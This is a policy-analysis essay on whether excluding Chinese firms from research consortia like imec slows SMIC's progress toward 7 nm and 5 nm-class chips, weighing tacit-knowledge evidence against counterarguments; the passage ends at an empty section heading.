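# Whether restricting research collaboration slows China's progress toward advanced logic nodes

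## What has been restricted, and what "slowing" means

Logic chips are the processors that run phones, servers and most other computers. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States make the most advanced ones. China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has been trying to catch up since 2000, with help from abroad for part of that time. Imec is a non-profit research centre in Leuven, Belgium, where the leading chipmakers share the cost of early research. During the 2010s it worked with SMIC and with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, but it has since phased that work out. It is still unclear whether ending such collaboration delays China's most advanced chips, or by how much.

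### What it takes to reach a node

A logic node is a generation of manufacturing technology for processor chips. Nodes are named in nanometres (14 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), a number that once tracked a real dimension of the transistor but no longer measures any feature. Transistor density is a better guide. A process counts as 7 nm-class if it packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's 7 nm family, roughly 90 to 100 million per square millimetre, whatever its maker calls it. SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1 and N+2. Analysts generally count SMIC's next, denser process, N+3, as 5 nm-class.

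A transistor is a switch whose gate controls whether current flows through a silicon channel. In older designs, the gate sat on top of a flat channel. As channels shrank, current leaked underneath even when the switch was off. The FinFET reduces this leakage by raising the channel into a thin fin, so that the gate can control it from three sides. Chipmakers adopted the FinFET at about the 16/14 nm node and kept it down to 3 nm, so every node at issue between China and the West in the past decade has used FinFETs.

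Chipmakers print these structures by using light to project a reduced image of a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest repeating pattern that one exposure can print has a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about λ / (2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics accept. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method, and its most advanced form uses a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, which puts the limit near 72 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a standard aperture of 0.33, which puts the limit near 20 nm. In practice, factories print pitches somewhat larger than these limits. The tightest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a pitch of around 40 nm, which a single exposure can print with EUV but not with DUV.

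Shivakumar (2024), in *Imec*, explains that EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and that only the Dutch toolmaker ASML sells them. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. That leaves Chinese factories with multi-patterning, which means building up a fine pattern by repeating coarser patterning steps. A factory can print every second line and then print the lines in between, or it can coat the sides of temporary lines with a thin film and keep the film as the pattern, which doubles the number of lines. Both methods work, but each repetition adds steps and cost, and a misalignment of a few nanometres between passes can ruin the chip.

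Bringing a node into production takes roughly three overlapping stages. The first is pathfinding, the early research that decides which materials, structures and process steps a future node will use. Luc Van den hove, imec's chief executive until April 2026, described this work in *Understanding imec* (2024), an interview published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In his account, imec screens many candidate ways of doing a step and narrows down the options, and then the companies take over.

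The next stage is integration, in which engineers find a sequence of steps that work together. Modern chip production involves more than 1,000 steps and 300 materials, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another think tank. The steps interfere with one another. Heat from a late step can shift atoms that an early step put in place, and a new etching recipe can work well on a test wafer but fail on one that has been through all the earlier steps.

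The last stage is raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a process has 1,000 steps and each step leaves 99.9% of chips unharmed, about 37% of the chips survive (0.999^1,000). If each step leaves 99.99% unharmed, about 90% survive. Real defects aren't spread so evenly across steps, but the arithmetic shows why factories spend months hunting faults that look negligible individually, and why a company can own the right machines and print a working chip but still be far from making chips profitably.

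Some of what engineers learn in these stages is codified knowledge, which can be written down in papers, patents, manuals and recipes. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down, such as which of forty settings to suspect when a batch goes wrong. Tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work together. Access to a lab is easier to refuse than access to a conference paper, which anyone with a subscription can read, and that is why research collaboration became a target for restriction.

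### How imec's programmes work

Imec is a precompetitive consortium, in which rival firms share the cost and results of research years before it leads to products. The government of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, set it up in 1984. Belgium has no large chipmaker to favour, which made it easier for competitors to join. According to imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026), imec now has more than 6,500 staff, and competitors work side by side in its cleanrooms.

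Imec's main instrument is the industrial affiliation programme, in which several companies research one topic together and share costs, risks and insights. According to Shivakumar, a company pays a fee to join, and imec shares its relevant existing knowledge, called "background" intellectual property. Imec owns what the programme produces, the "foreground" property, and licenses it to every participating partner. Those results become background for the next programme, so the shared stock grows. A firm that drops out loses its claim to the results of later programmes, though its engineers keep what they have learned. Partners can pick single programmes, unlike at Sematech, the former American consortium, where members had to take everything or nothing. They can also hire imec for private research or prototyping. "Working with imec" can therefore mean anything from helping to choose the next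 decade's transistor to having a small batch of test chips made.

Member firms also post engineers, called assignees, to imec's laboratory. Imec lists assignees "permanently on site" among its regular ways of dealing with partners, alongside steering committees and twice-yearly technical weeks. Shivakumar counts assignees as a strength because they bring tacit knowledge of real production into imec. For China, the knowledge that matters is what engineers take home from the laboratory. It is reasonable to expect people who spend years on a shared pilot line to take knowledge home, but the published descriptions of imec's model don't measure this.

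TSMC shows how long the path can be. It joined imec's inner circle of core partners in 2005 and sent a researcher to Leuven in 2006 to work on a prototype EUV machine. It ordered a development tool for delivery in 2013 and used EUV in volume production in 2019. That is thirteen years from the first assignee to the factory, for an unusually difficult technology. Imec's founding brief was to work three to ten years ahead of industry's needs, and Van den hove told CSIS that its strongest work lies three or four generations ahead of manufacturing. (He called these "N+3" and "N+4", which have nothing to do with SMIC's process names.)

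Contracts with imec run for years. ASML's latest agreement lasts five years, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML and imec sign strategic partnership agreement*, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron began a new five-year phase of its partnership with imec in June 2025 (imec, 2025). Both are equipment suppliers, and a chipmaker's terms may be shorter. Still, commitments of this length help explain why imec took years to leave China.

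### How imec withdrew from China

Imec's ties with China grew through the 2010s. According to CEPA, China was a growing market for imec at the time. Techzine's *Imec forced to cut ties with China* describes close work with SMIC and Huawei that led to joint ventures, including one with SMIC in 2015.

The first restrictions came from the US Commerce Department, which in 2019 placed Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not ship American technology without a licence. SMIC came under US export restrictions in 2020 (Electronics360, *Chinese foundry SMIC to take full control of SMNC*, 2025), when the department added it to the same list.

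Imec's response became public in 2024, when Politico reported that the centre had "drastically" cut back its work with Chinese partners. Techzine attributes the statement to imec, while van Gerven's *Imec is backing off from China* attributes it to the Flemish economy ministry, which oversees imec. The difference matters little, because Van den hove said the same thing on the record to CSIS on 19 March 2024. Asked whether imec still drew members from China, he said it had five or ten years earlier but had since "drastically reduced" the work. He added that imec now voluntarily followed US export-control rules in full, although European rules were a little more tolerant.

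Imec's decision to end its work with Chinese parties was legally voluntary, but calling it that somewhat understates the outside pressure. Van Gerven points out that imec's partners and customers had already backed away from China under American pressure, and that imec was seeking European Chips Act money to which governments would probably attach conditions. The Flemish economy minister had also said that imec should focus mainly on "like-minded countries". However, *Fragmented Europe* (Bartsch and Wessling, eds., 2026) concludes in its chapter on Belgium that Belgian policymakers had limited direct influence on the decision and that US export-control policy drove it. The chapter describes a phase-out rather than an abrupt termination, which fits Techzine's report that imec was completing its ongoing commitments to Chinese parties.

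It is harder to establish whether any of this work continues. Around 2024 Van den hove told visiting journalists, CEPA among them, that only "non-critical" Chinese projects remained and that imec was winding them down "at a very high speed". In October 2024 Shivakumar wrote that the world's top chip firms, except the major Chinese ones, took part in imec's programmes. *Accelerating chip-based innovations as a strategic partner in the Netherlands* (2026), an imec leaflet from May 2026, lists the organisation's offices and includes none in China. Imec could still have Chinese contracts without an office there, and it does not appear to have announced the end of its last Chinese project. Joint work on advanced logic has most likely stopped, but a few peripheral projects may remain.

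Vigne (2026), in *Belgium*, counts 266 links between Belgian universities and Chinese institutions, eight of which concern semiconductors. Nearly 60% of the links involve student exchanges, and about a third involve joint research. In January 2024, Flanders stopped new publicly funded collaborations with seven Chinese universities close to the military, but academic cooperation in general continues. The restriction at issue is therefore fairly narrow. It ends access to the shared pilot line and the placement of assignees, but leaves most ordinary academic cooperation in place.

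### What would count as slowing

A restriction slowed China if China reached a node later than it would have without the restriction. The difference between the two dates is the counterfactual delay, and only the actual date can be observed. For example, if SMIC reached a node in 2026 and would otherwise have reached it in 2025, the delay is one year.

People often use a number that is easier to find instead, the gap between SMIC and the industry leader, TSMC. ITIF (2024), a Washington technology think tank, put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. It also quoted the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson as saying that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. A steady gap doesn't show whether the restrictions slowed China. Without them, the gap might have closed, or it might have widened if the restrictions pushed Beijing into spending that it would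 not otherwise have done. The gap also depends on TSMC's progress, so a setback there would shrink it without any Chinese progress.

Even the observable date depends on what counts as reaching a node. The most visible milestone is the first chip, which outsiders can often date by teardown (taking a finished chip apart and measuring it to learn how it was made). A first chip proves that the process can work, but outsiders can't tell from it how many others failed.

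A second measure is the date of volume production at good yield. This is the measure that matters for supplying phones or data centres, but it is much harder to observe because chipmakers keep their yield figures secret. It also requires a threshold for what counts as good yield. A 30% yield may be tolerable for a small chip that a backer badly wants but ruinous for a large one, because a large chip has more area where defects can occur.

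The third measure is cost per working chip, which is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. In an invented example, a wafer costs $10,000 to process and has room for 600 chips, of which 80% work, so each working chip costs about $21. If extra patterning steps add a fifth to the wafer cost and the yield halves to 40%, each working chip costs $50. This measure is in money, but it can be converted to years by estimating when the cost will fall to a level that an unsubsidised buyer would pay.

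The three measures can differ for the same company. In October 2023 Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, said that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the equipment it already had. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which reports the remark, adds that yields may be lower and costs higher than with advanced Western machines, but that firms with cheap capital and a protected home market can still be formidable competitors. If that is right, a restriction could barely delay the first chip yet raise costs heavily and for a long time. People who disagree about whether the controls are working may be looking at different measures.

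### Why the effect is hard to isolate

China lost access to some chipmaking equipment in the same years that it lost research ties. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted equipment for Chinese logic production at 16/14 nm and below. It tightened the rules a year later, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. Any delay in SMIC's nodes after about 2020 therefore has at least two possible causes, lost research ties and lost equipment. When SMIC has explained a delay, it has tended to blame equipment. CSIS recounts that in February 2023 the company warned that mass production at a new plant might slip by one to two quarters because of "difficulties in securing key equipment". But that warning concerned the opening of one factory rather than the arrival of a node, and a company can notice missing equipment more easily than research conversations that never took place.

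Imec adopted American export rules as its own policy, so the research and equipment restrictions share a cause and almost necessarily overlap. SMIC also lost access gradually, so there is no single cutoff date for a simple before-and-after comparison.

The equipment rules also restricted know-how, because the October 2022 package covered "US persons" as well as machines. American Affairs reports that the leading American toolmakers had to pull their US personnel out of Chinese factories, particularly SMIC's. Those engineers install and maintain the tools, and they have a good deal of tacit knowledge about how other customers use them. If SMIC's yields suffered afterwards, the cause may have been the loss of American field engineers rather than the loss of collaboration with Belgian researchers.

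Other factors, by contrast, helped China advance and could hide a real delay. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled Dutch and Japanese equipment before those countries' controls took full effect, and Beijing put more money into the industry. CSIS calls it "a hypothesis" that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China's progress in microelectronics. It was writing about the whole set of controls, and restrictions on research collaboration are a small part of that set.

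It helps to write down the comparison that is wanted. Let T(R, E) be the date on which China reaches a given node, where R is 1 if research ties are cut and 0 if they are open, and E is 1 if equipment controls apply and 0 if they don't. The world supplies T(1, 1). The total effect of Western policy is T(1, 1) − T(0, 0), and most public argument is about that. The effect of closing research collaboration, given that the equipment controls exist and are unlikely to go away, is

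T(1, 1) − T(0, 1).

The slowdown caused by restricting collaboration could be much smaller than the total slowdown from all the restrictions, or even zero, because a company that cannot buy an EUV machine gains little from learning how to run one. It could also be large, because a factory limited to DUV and multi-patterning needs more process skill per chip and would benefit more from good advice. The size depends on what Chinese engineers learned in joint work, whether they could have learned it elsewhere, and which node is in question. The effect on a given node is also hard to judge because imec works years ahead of the factory. The chips that SMIC shipped in the early 2020s could still draw on research done while the ties were open, and a loss that began around 2020 might not show until the end of the decade.

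## The case that closing consortia denies China process knowledge

The argument for keeping Chinese companies out of research consortia has five steps:

1. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip process is tacit.
2. Tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work side by side.
3. Consortia such as imec are a place where engineers from different companies do that.
4. China can't quickly find or build another source that is as good.
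5. Excluding Chinese engineers therefore delays China's advanced nodes.

If the first four claims are true, closing consortia should cause some delay. There is good evidence that process knowledge is largely tacit and spreads through personal contact, but much less evidence on how much of it spreads at consortia.

### Who makes the case

Most officials and analysts who want to deny China chipmaking technology focus on machines. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations think tank. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, called controls on chipmaking equipment "the single most decisive leverage point" that the United States has in its technology competition with China. The section on servicing comes closest to addressing know-how. American toolmakers have stopped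 supporting advanced Chinese factories, but firms from allied countries still keep staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities, as maintenance engineers rather than researchers, and McGuire wants Washington to stop them.

McGuire also cites a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Sullivan was talking about export controls. The House select committee on China, whose October 2025 report McGuire endorses in full, likewise investigated equipment sales. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Saif Khan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave knowledge a larger role, listing the "clustering of know-how" among the reasons so few firms can make the best chips at a profit. He wanted governments to police technology transfer through licensing,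 investment and mergers, a list that omits joint research.

The people who do speak about imec are brief. The Flemish economy minister called for imec to concentrate on like-minded countries but didn't say what China would lose. According to CEPA's *Belgium Is Not Just Chocolate and Beer, It's Also Semiconductors*, governments covet imec's knowledge and fear it "ending up in the wrong hands". CEPA researcher Anda Bologa goes further in *Europe's Chip Poster Boy Navigates Global Tensions*, calling imec "a powerful weapon" with which Europe can beat off China's semiconductor ambitions, though mainly as a reason to fund it. Techzine predicted that China's further progress would be "a lot harder" without imec's help. In July 2021 Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer then at the Center for a New American Security, called imec "really a unique facility" and said he would be "stunned" if the Biden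 administration were not raising it with the European Union, according to Bloomberg's *The U.S.-China Tech Conflict Front Line Goes Through Belgium*.

None of these people estimates the delay. The best evidence for their view comes from sociologists and economists who were studying something else.

### Why written instructions aren't enough

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins later studied how it passes between laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) uses the term for both the mysterious feel of a skilled experimenter and the tricks that journals had no room to print.

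Collins first studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching research grant applications and citations. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The study had an unusually clear test of whether a laboratory had learned the technique, because its laser either worked or didn't.

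*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, some with internal reports as well as papers. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the papers left out. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show that the lead between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. People who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, and the laser failed. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

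Laboratories also learned through contact what they could ignore. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

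Collins also mentions that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. The delay was real but short, and skilled outsiders can sometimes work out a technique on their own. Visits often failed at first because the hosts did not understand their own device well enough to know what to pass on. A TEA laser was also a small device that an experienced builder could put together in days or weeks, whereas a chip process has far more places where a missing detail could go unnoticed.

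Collins's sapphire study describes a much longer delay. A sapphire crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how long it rings once set vibrating. By 1998, about twenty years after a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, no Western laboratory had managed more than about 50 million. Much of the skill lay in hanging the crystal so that it lost almost no energy to the thread. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow that year, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

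Collins attributes only part of those twenty years to missing tacit knowledge. Some Western physicists had also doubted that the Russian results were real, and people try less hard to copy something they don't believe in. A few weeks of joint work were enough to pass on the skill, and the Glasgow physicist could then take it elsewhere. If chip research is at all similar, ending a collaboration after several years denies China much less knowledge than never starting it would have.

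Nuclear weapons offer a case closer in scale to a chip factory. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* retells the Soviet case. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, but needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

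Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked, so missing know-how doesn't explain all four years. The British case gives more reason to doubt that a few well-placed people can carry a technology home, because Britain took longer than the original project even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a country willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. The equivalent in chipmaking would be a first working chip made at a very low yield. If the comparison holds, missing know-how should affect SMIC's yields and costs more than the date of its first chip at a node.

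### How know-how gets lost between chip factories

Economists have studied tacit knowledge in chipmaking itself, for which lasers and bombs are only analogies. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) uses data from a University of California, Berkeley, project that compared factories around the world. It reports that many process steps rest on "art and know-how rather than science". New equipment often arrives with a new recipe, and engineers understand neither very well.

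The study tracked defect density, the number of defects per square centimetre of wafer. Factories that started a new process with many defects found it very hard to catch up with those that had started with few, especially in the most advanced processes, as one would expect if know-how leaks slowly between competitors through channels such as job changes and technical journals. The study also simulated the cost of poor yields, using real yields from eight memory-chip processes and an assumed cost of $1,000 per wafer. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15 to make. One early entrant with poor yields paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yields, which nearly doubled its costs.

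In a later paper, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), two of the same economists, Hatch and Mowery, studied what happens when a company moves a process from its development line to the factory that will use it for mass production. They found that some of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it, so the company effectively loses it in the move. Companies did better if they had a dedicated development line, if that line was close to the factory, and if both sites used the same equipment.

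Research on moving a process between one company's own factories is probably the best evidence that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge. Staff at both sites have every manual and no reason to keep secrets, yet they still lose knowledge in the move. But the same research is also somewhat encouraging for China. Factories learned faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, so learning didn't depend only on making more chips. A company with generous state support can pay for many engineers.

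Intel deals with the problem through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory duplicates the equipment, settings and procedures of the factory that developed the process, including details that look irrelevant. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes this as a trade-off between learning and process change, since a factory that must copy everything gives up chances to improve the process. If Intel fully understood its process, it would need to copy only the parts that mattered.

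TSMC also moved people. TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025) summarises a July 2025 interview in which Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, discussed the company's Arizona factory. According to the summary, TSMC needed hundreds of Taiwanese engineers on site to start up a process that was already two generations behind its best. Miller attributes this to chipmaking expertise being spread across many specialists, and says that a factory missing a tenth of that expertise will make chips that don't work. TSMC says that yields in Arizona now match those in Taiwan. Miller also credits much of SMIC's progress to engineers it hired from foreign firms. This evidence is about factories and recruitment rather than consortia.

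TSMC's Arizona fab is good evidence that know-how travels with people, but it also complicates the case for closing consortia. If TSMC needs hundreds of its own engineers to move one of its own processes, a small team of assignees can't bring a whole process home from imec in Leuven, only narrower knowledge.

### What an assignee can learn that a paper omits

Many outside engineers work at imec. Around 2014, almost 700 of its staff of about 2,200, nearly a third, were industrial residents and guest researchers, according to Nelson's *imec joins ASCENT for advanced nanoelectronics*. In 2024 Van den hove told CSIS that most of the big chip companies had "huge teams" there. In imec's programme on stacking chips, its own researchers work alongside engineers from partner companies and key suppliers, according to 3D InCites, a trade publication. Dealing with industrial residents is also part of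 the job advertised in imec's *R&D Engineer Advanced Patterning Applications*.

What these engineers learn is a matter of inference from the kind of work that imec does. Four things stand out.

Researchers rarely publish papers about the materials they tried and abandoned. A company's assignee at a consortium is there when the team abandons a material and hears why. Collins would call this concealed knowledge, the least mysterious kind of tacit knowledge, which people leave out of print because they lack space or want to keep it to themselves. It may be the most valuable kind for a chipmaker.

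**Process margins.** A recipe gives a setting, but engineers in a factory also need to know how far the setting can drift before chips start to fail. A paper might report a clean pattern at a certain exposure dose, while an engineer who saw the whole series of test wafers might know that the lines start to break if the dose falls by 3%. A process with such a narrow margin can produce a clean image for a conference and still be useless in a factory, where every machine drifts slightly over months of use.

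**How tools behave together.** A new etching machine may work well on film from one deposition machine and badly on nominally identical film from another. This fits a problem Collins calls mismatched salience, in which each side pays attention to different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention the film and the newcomer doesn't think to ask. They discover the gap by watching each other work. Imec is a particularly good place to do this for lithography. Van den hove said ASML installs the first machine of every generation there, and imec then develops the process around it.

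New lithography needs new photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and the resist has to be ready when factories adopt the machine. Van den hove described coordinating suppliers and chipmakers as a large part of imec's job. An employee whom a company assigns to imec can see whose resist works and whose is a year late. Some of this is gossip, but it helps the company decide when to order equipment.

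Rivals limit what they tell one another. None of the laser laboratories Collins studied reported an outright refusal to allow a visit, but some hosts answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist described the approach as "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". TSMC's engineers have much more to lose, and they presumably don't explain their factory yields to the engineers from other companies who work beside them. Assignees probably learn a lot about the shared experiments but little about what other members do in their own facilities.

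### Whether China could replace imec

China can afford to build a pilot line like imec's. Van den hove put imec's total investment in its line at more than $5 billion over forty years, which is modest next to China's chip subsidies. The equipment and partners are harder to get. A Chinese consortium can't buy an EUV machine, let alone receive the first of each generation, and it is hard to imagine Intel, Samsung and TSMC sending teams to work there. Van den hove also emphasised how long it takes fierce competitors to trust a shared laboratory. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but imec has in fact had four decades to build that trust.

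Chinese companies could not easily replace imec with another foreign institute, because most of the alternatives are imec's partners. Imec works closely with the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York, Leti in France and a new Japanese centre for leading-edge chips, according to the CSIS report that The Republic of Agora (2024) reprinted. These partnerships don't prove that all of the institutes would turn a Chinese company away.

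China also has its own research centre, the Shanghai institute ICRD, which the United States has put on the Entity List. McGuire says ICRD's affiliate GTX exists to get around the restrictions, and that foreign firms can still support the institute through it.

This part of the argument has a weakness, because China can get some of the knowledge it needs without replacing imec as an institution. It can hire engineers or learn from the toolmakers' staff who still work in its factories. McGuire complains about those staff because they are useful. But a service engineer knows a particular machine, and a recruit from a factory mostly knows what that factory chose to do. Neither is likely to know much about the options that researchers rejected for a node that nobody has built yet, so imec would be hard to replace as a source of that knowledge.

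### Whether early research helps a factory

The main objection is that imec, whose strongest work lies three or four generations ahead of manufacturing, does its research too early to matter much. Albany works somewhat nearer to production, but yield improves through fault-finding in the factory that makes the chips. Hatch and Mowery found that knowledge is lost even when a company moves a process out of its own development line. Far more should be lost when a process moves from a shared line in Leuven to a factory in Shanghai with different tools and staff. Imec's research might help SMIC choose a transistor for the next decade, but it wouldn't explain failures in current production.

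This objection seems largely right about yield. Hatch and Mowery's evidence counts against the claim that imec taught SMIC to run a factory well. The usual reply is that early research saves time in a different way, because a company learns from it which approaches to avoid.

An invented example shows how much time knowing what fails could save. Suppose there are eight plausible ways to make one layer of a chip, only one works, and each takes four months to test. A company that tests them one at a time in random order will need 4.5 tests on average, or 18 months. If its engineers already know that six of the eight fail, they will need only 1.5 tests on average, or 6 months. They save a year on one layer without learning anything about factory yield. This saving is worth having even if yields start out poor. Appleyard and colleagues found that, for memory chips, arriving late cost companies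 more than starting with bad yields did.

The saving shrinks if the company can run tests in parallel. With two tests at a time, it takes an average of 10 months without the knowledge and 4 months with it. With all eight at once, it finishes in 4 months either way, so lacking the knowledge means running six unnecessary experiments rather than losing a year. A rich enough company can therefore spend money to avoid some of the delay. It can only do this up to a point, because a node involves many such choices and they affect one another. Van den hove said there are always more options to investigate than imec has the capacity for, at a time when imec's annual budget was over $1 billion.

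A follower can also learn some of what works by studying the leader's chips. By the time SMIC attempts a node, TSMC has usually been selling chips from it for years, and anyone can take one apart to see which transistor design and metals TSMC chose. Knowing which approaches failed is therefore most useful to the leaders, and to a follower that has to use a different process because it can't buy the same machines.

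A second reply fits China's position better. Research that is far upstream for TSMC may be what a company several years behind needs now. Imec keeps some of its older processes running. One of its job notices, *FEOL Integration R&D Engineer*, is for an engineer working on the steps that build the transistors, who would help set up established processes at customers' own sites. In another, *R&D Process Integration Engineer (Pathfinding Integration)*, even the duties of engineers on early research include keeping standard processes stable and raising their yield. A pilot line runs far fewer wafers than a factory, and neither notice concerns Chinese customers. Still, this work is much closer to production than "three or four generations ahead" suggests. In 2015, imec, Huawei and Qualcomm joined SMIC in a research company whose first target was 14 nm, a node Intel was already manufacturing in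 volume.

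## The case that restriction does little or costs too much

Critics of the restrictions say almost as little about imec as supporters do. Most argue about chips and chipmaking machines, so their points need some adapting to apply to shared research. They say that SMIC reached 7 nm-class production despite the restrictions, that process knowledge gets to China by other routes, and that shutting China out costs the West too much. Critics often make these arguments together, but any one could be right even if the others are wrong.

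### SMIC got there anyway

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made on its N+2 process. An editorial in Chinese state media responded that "extreme suppression by the US has failed", according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing".

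This is hard to dispute if the controls are judged by Washington's own goals. The first Trump administration tried to keep SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm. According to CSIS, the October 2022 controls went further and aimed to push Chinese manufacturing back to a level less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC went past both limits.

But nobody set a target like that for ending research collaboration. Its effect has to be judged by how long SMIC took to make a working chip, and the chip itself shows only that SMIC succeeded. To show that ending research ties had no effect, critics would have to show that SMIC would have succeeded no sooner with full access to imec's programmes. The title of Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) makes the same distinction for the controls as a whole.

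The timing makes the phone an even weaker test of the restrictions. SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, before the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC received significant foreign technical advice before and after October 2022, though afterwards only from people who weren't "US persons". If SMIC succeeded with foreign advice, its success doesn't show that it could have succeeded without it.

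Critics also disagree about how impressive the chip was. An essay in ChinaFile, an online magazine, warns that tighter equipment controls may prove "self-defeating", but it also doubts that SMIC had achieved something major, since outsiders didn't know the chip's yield or energy use. If those doubts are right, SMIC had only made a first 7 nm chip, and there could still be a long delay before it reached good yields at a tolerable cost.

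### Other routes into China

During the first industrial revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the knowledge of how to build it. The technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe, and Britain dropped the bans in the mid-nineteenth century. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study of AI processors, calls this the classic example of export controls failing to stop technology from spreading.

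China has more ways to acquire foreign technology than Britain's rivals did. It can read papers, hire engineers, take finished chips apart and, in some cases, steal data. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that governments can probably control chipmaking machines, which are heavy and hard to install, but can't reliably stop chips or design software from crossing borders. They don't extend the point to research, but by the same reasoning codified knowledge would be at least as hard to stop as software, while tacit knowledge would be harder to smuggle.

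The British example is about whether a technology spreads, and the study describes that diffusion as "eventual". By that standard, a ban that held rivals back for ten years and then collapsed would count as a failure, even though it would achieve the aim of a government trying to stay a few years ahead in chips.

The effect of closing a route depends on how good the next-best one is. Suppose, as an invented example, that SMIC's engineers could solve a patterning problem in six months through joint work at a consortium, or in nine months by working from papers with some recruits. Closing the consortium would then delay SMIC by three months. If the second route also took six months, there would be no delay.

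This argument assumes the routes are substitutes, but they may also depend on one another. The laser builders Collins studied couldn't get a laser working from papers without personal contact. If chip research is similar, ending joint work would also reduce what Chinese engineers can learn from papers and teardowns, so they would lose more than one route.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to recruiting experts from abroad. CSIS reports that China's Qiming programme, which recruits foreign and overseas Chinese experts, offers signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Paying the top bonus to a hundred engineers would cost $70 million, less than 1% of the price of the $7.6 billion plant SMIC was building in 2023. It is probably harder to find people with the right knowledge who are willing to move. Recruits' knowledge also starts to go out of date when they leave their old employer,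 whereas a company in a research consortium keeps learning as the research advances.

Chinese officials used to argue that China needed foreign partners. In 2000 Hu Qili, then minister of information industry, pointed out that South Korea's chipmakers had grown rich by cooperating with American and Japanese firms, and said it was "absolutely impossible" for China to compete by developing chips behind closed doors. When Premier Li Keqiang visited imec in October 2018, he stressed the "vast business opportunities" of working with the world's largest market, according to Bloomberg. Hu was talking about foreign cooperation in general and Li was making a sales pitch, so neither remark shows that imec was irreplaceable. But both men evidently thought China could gain from working openly with foreigners.

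### What exclusion costs the West

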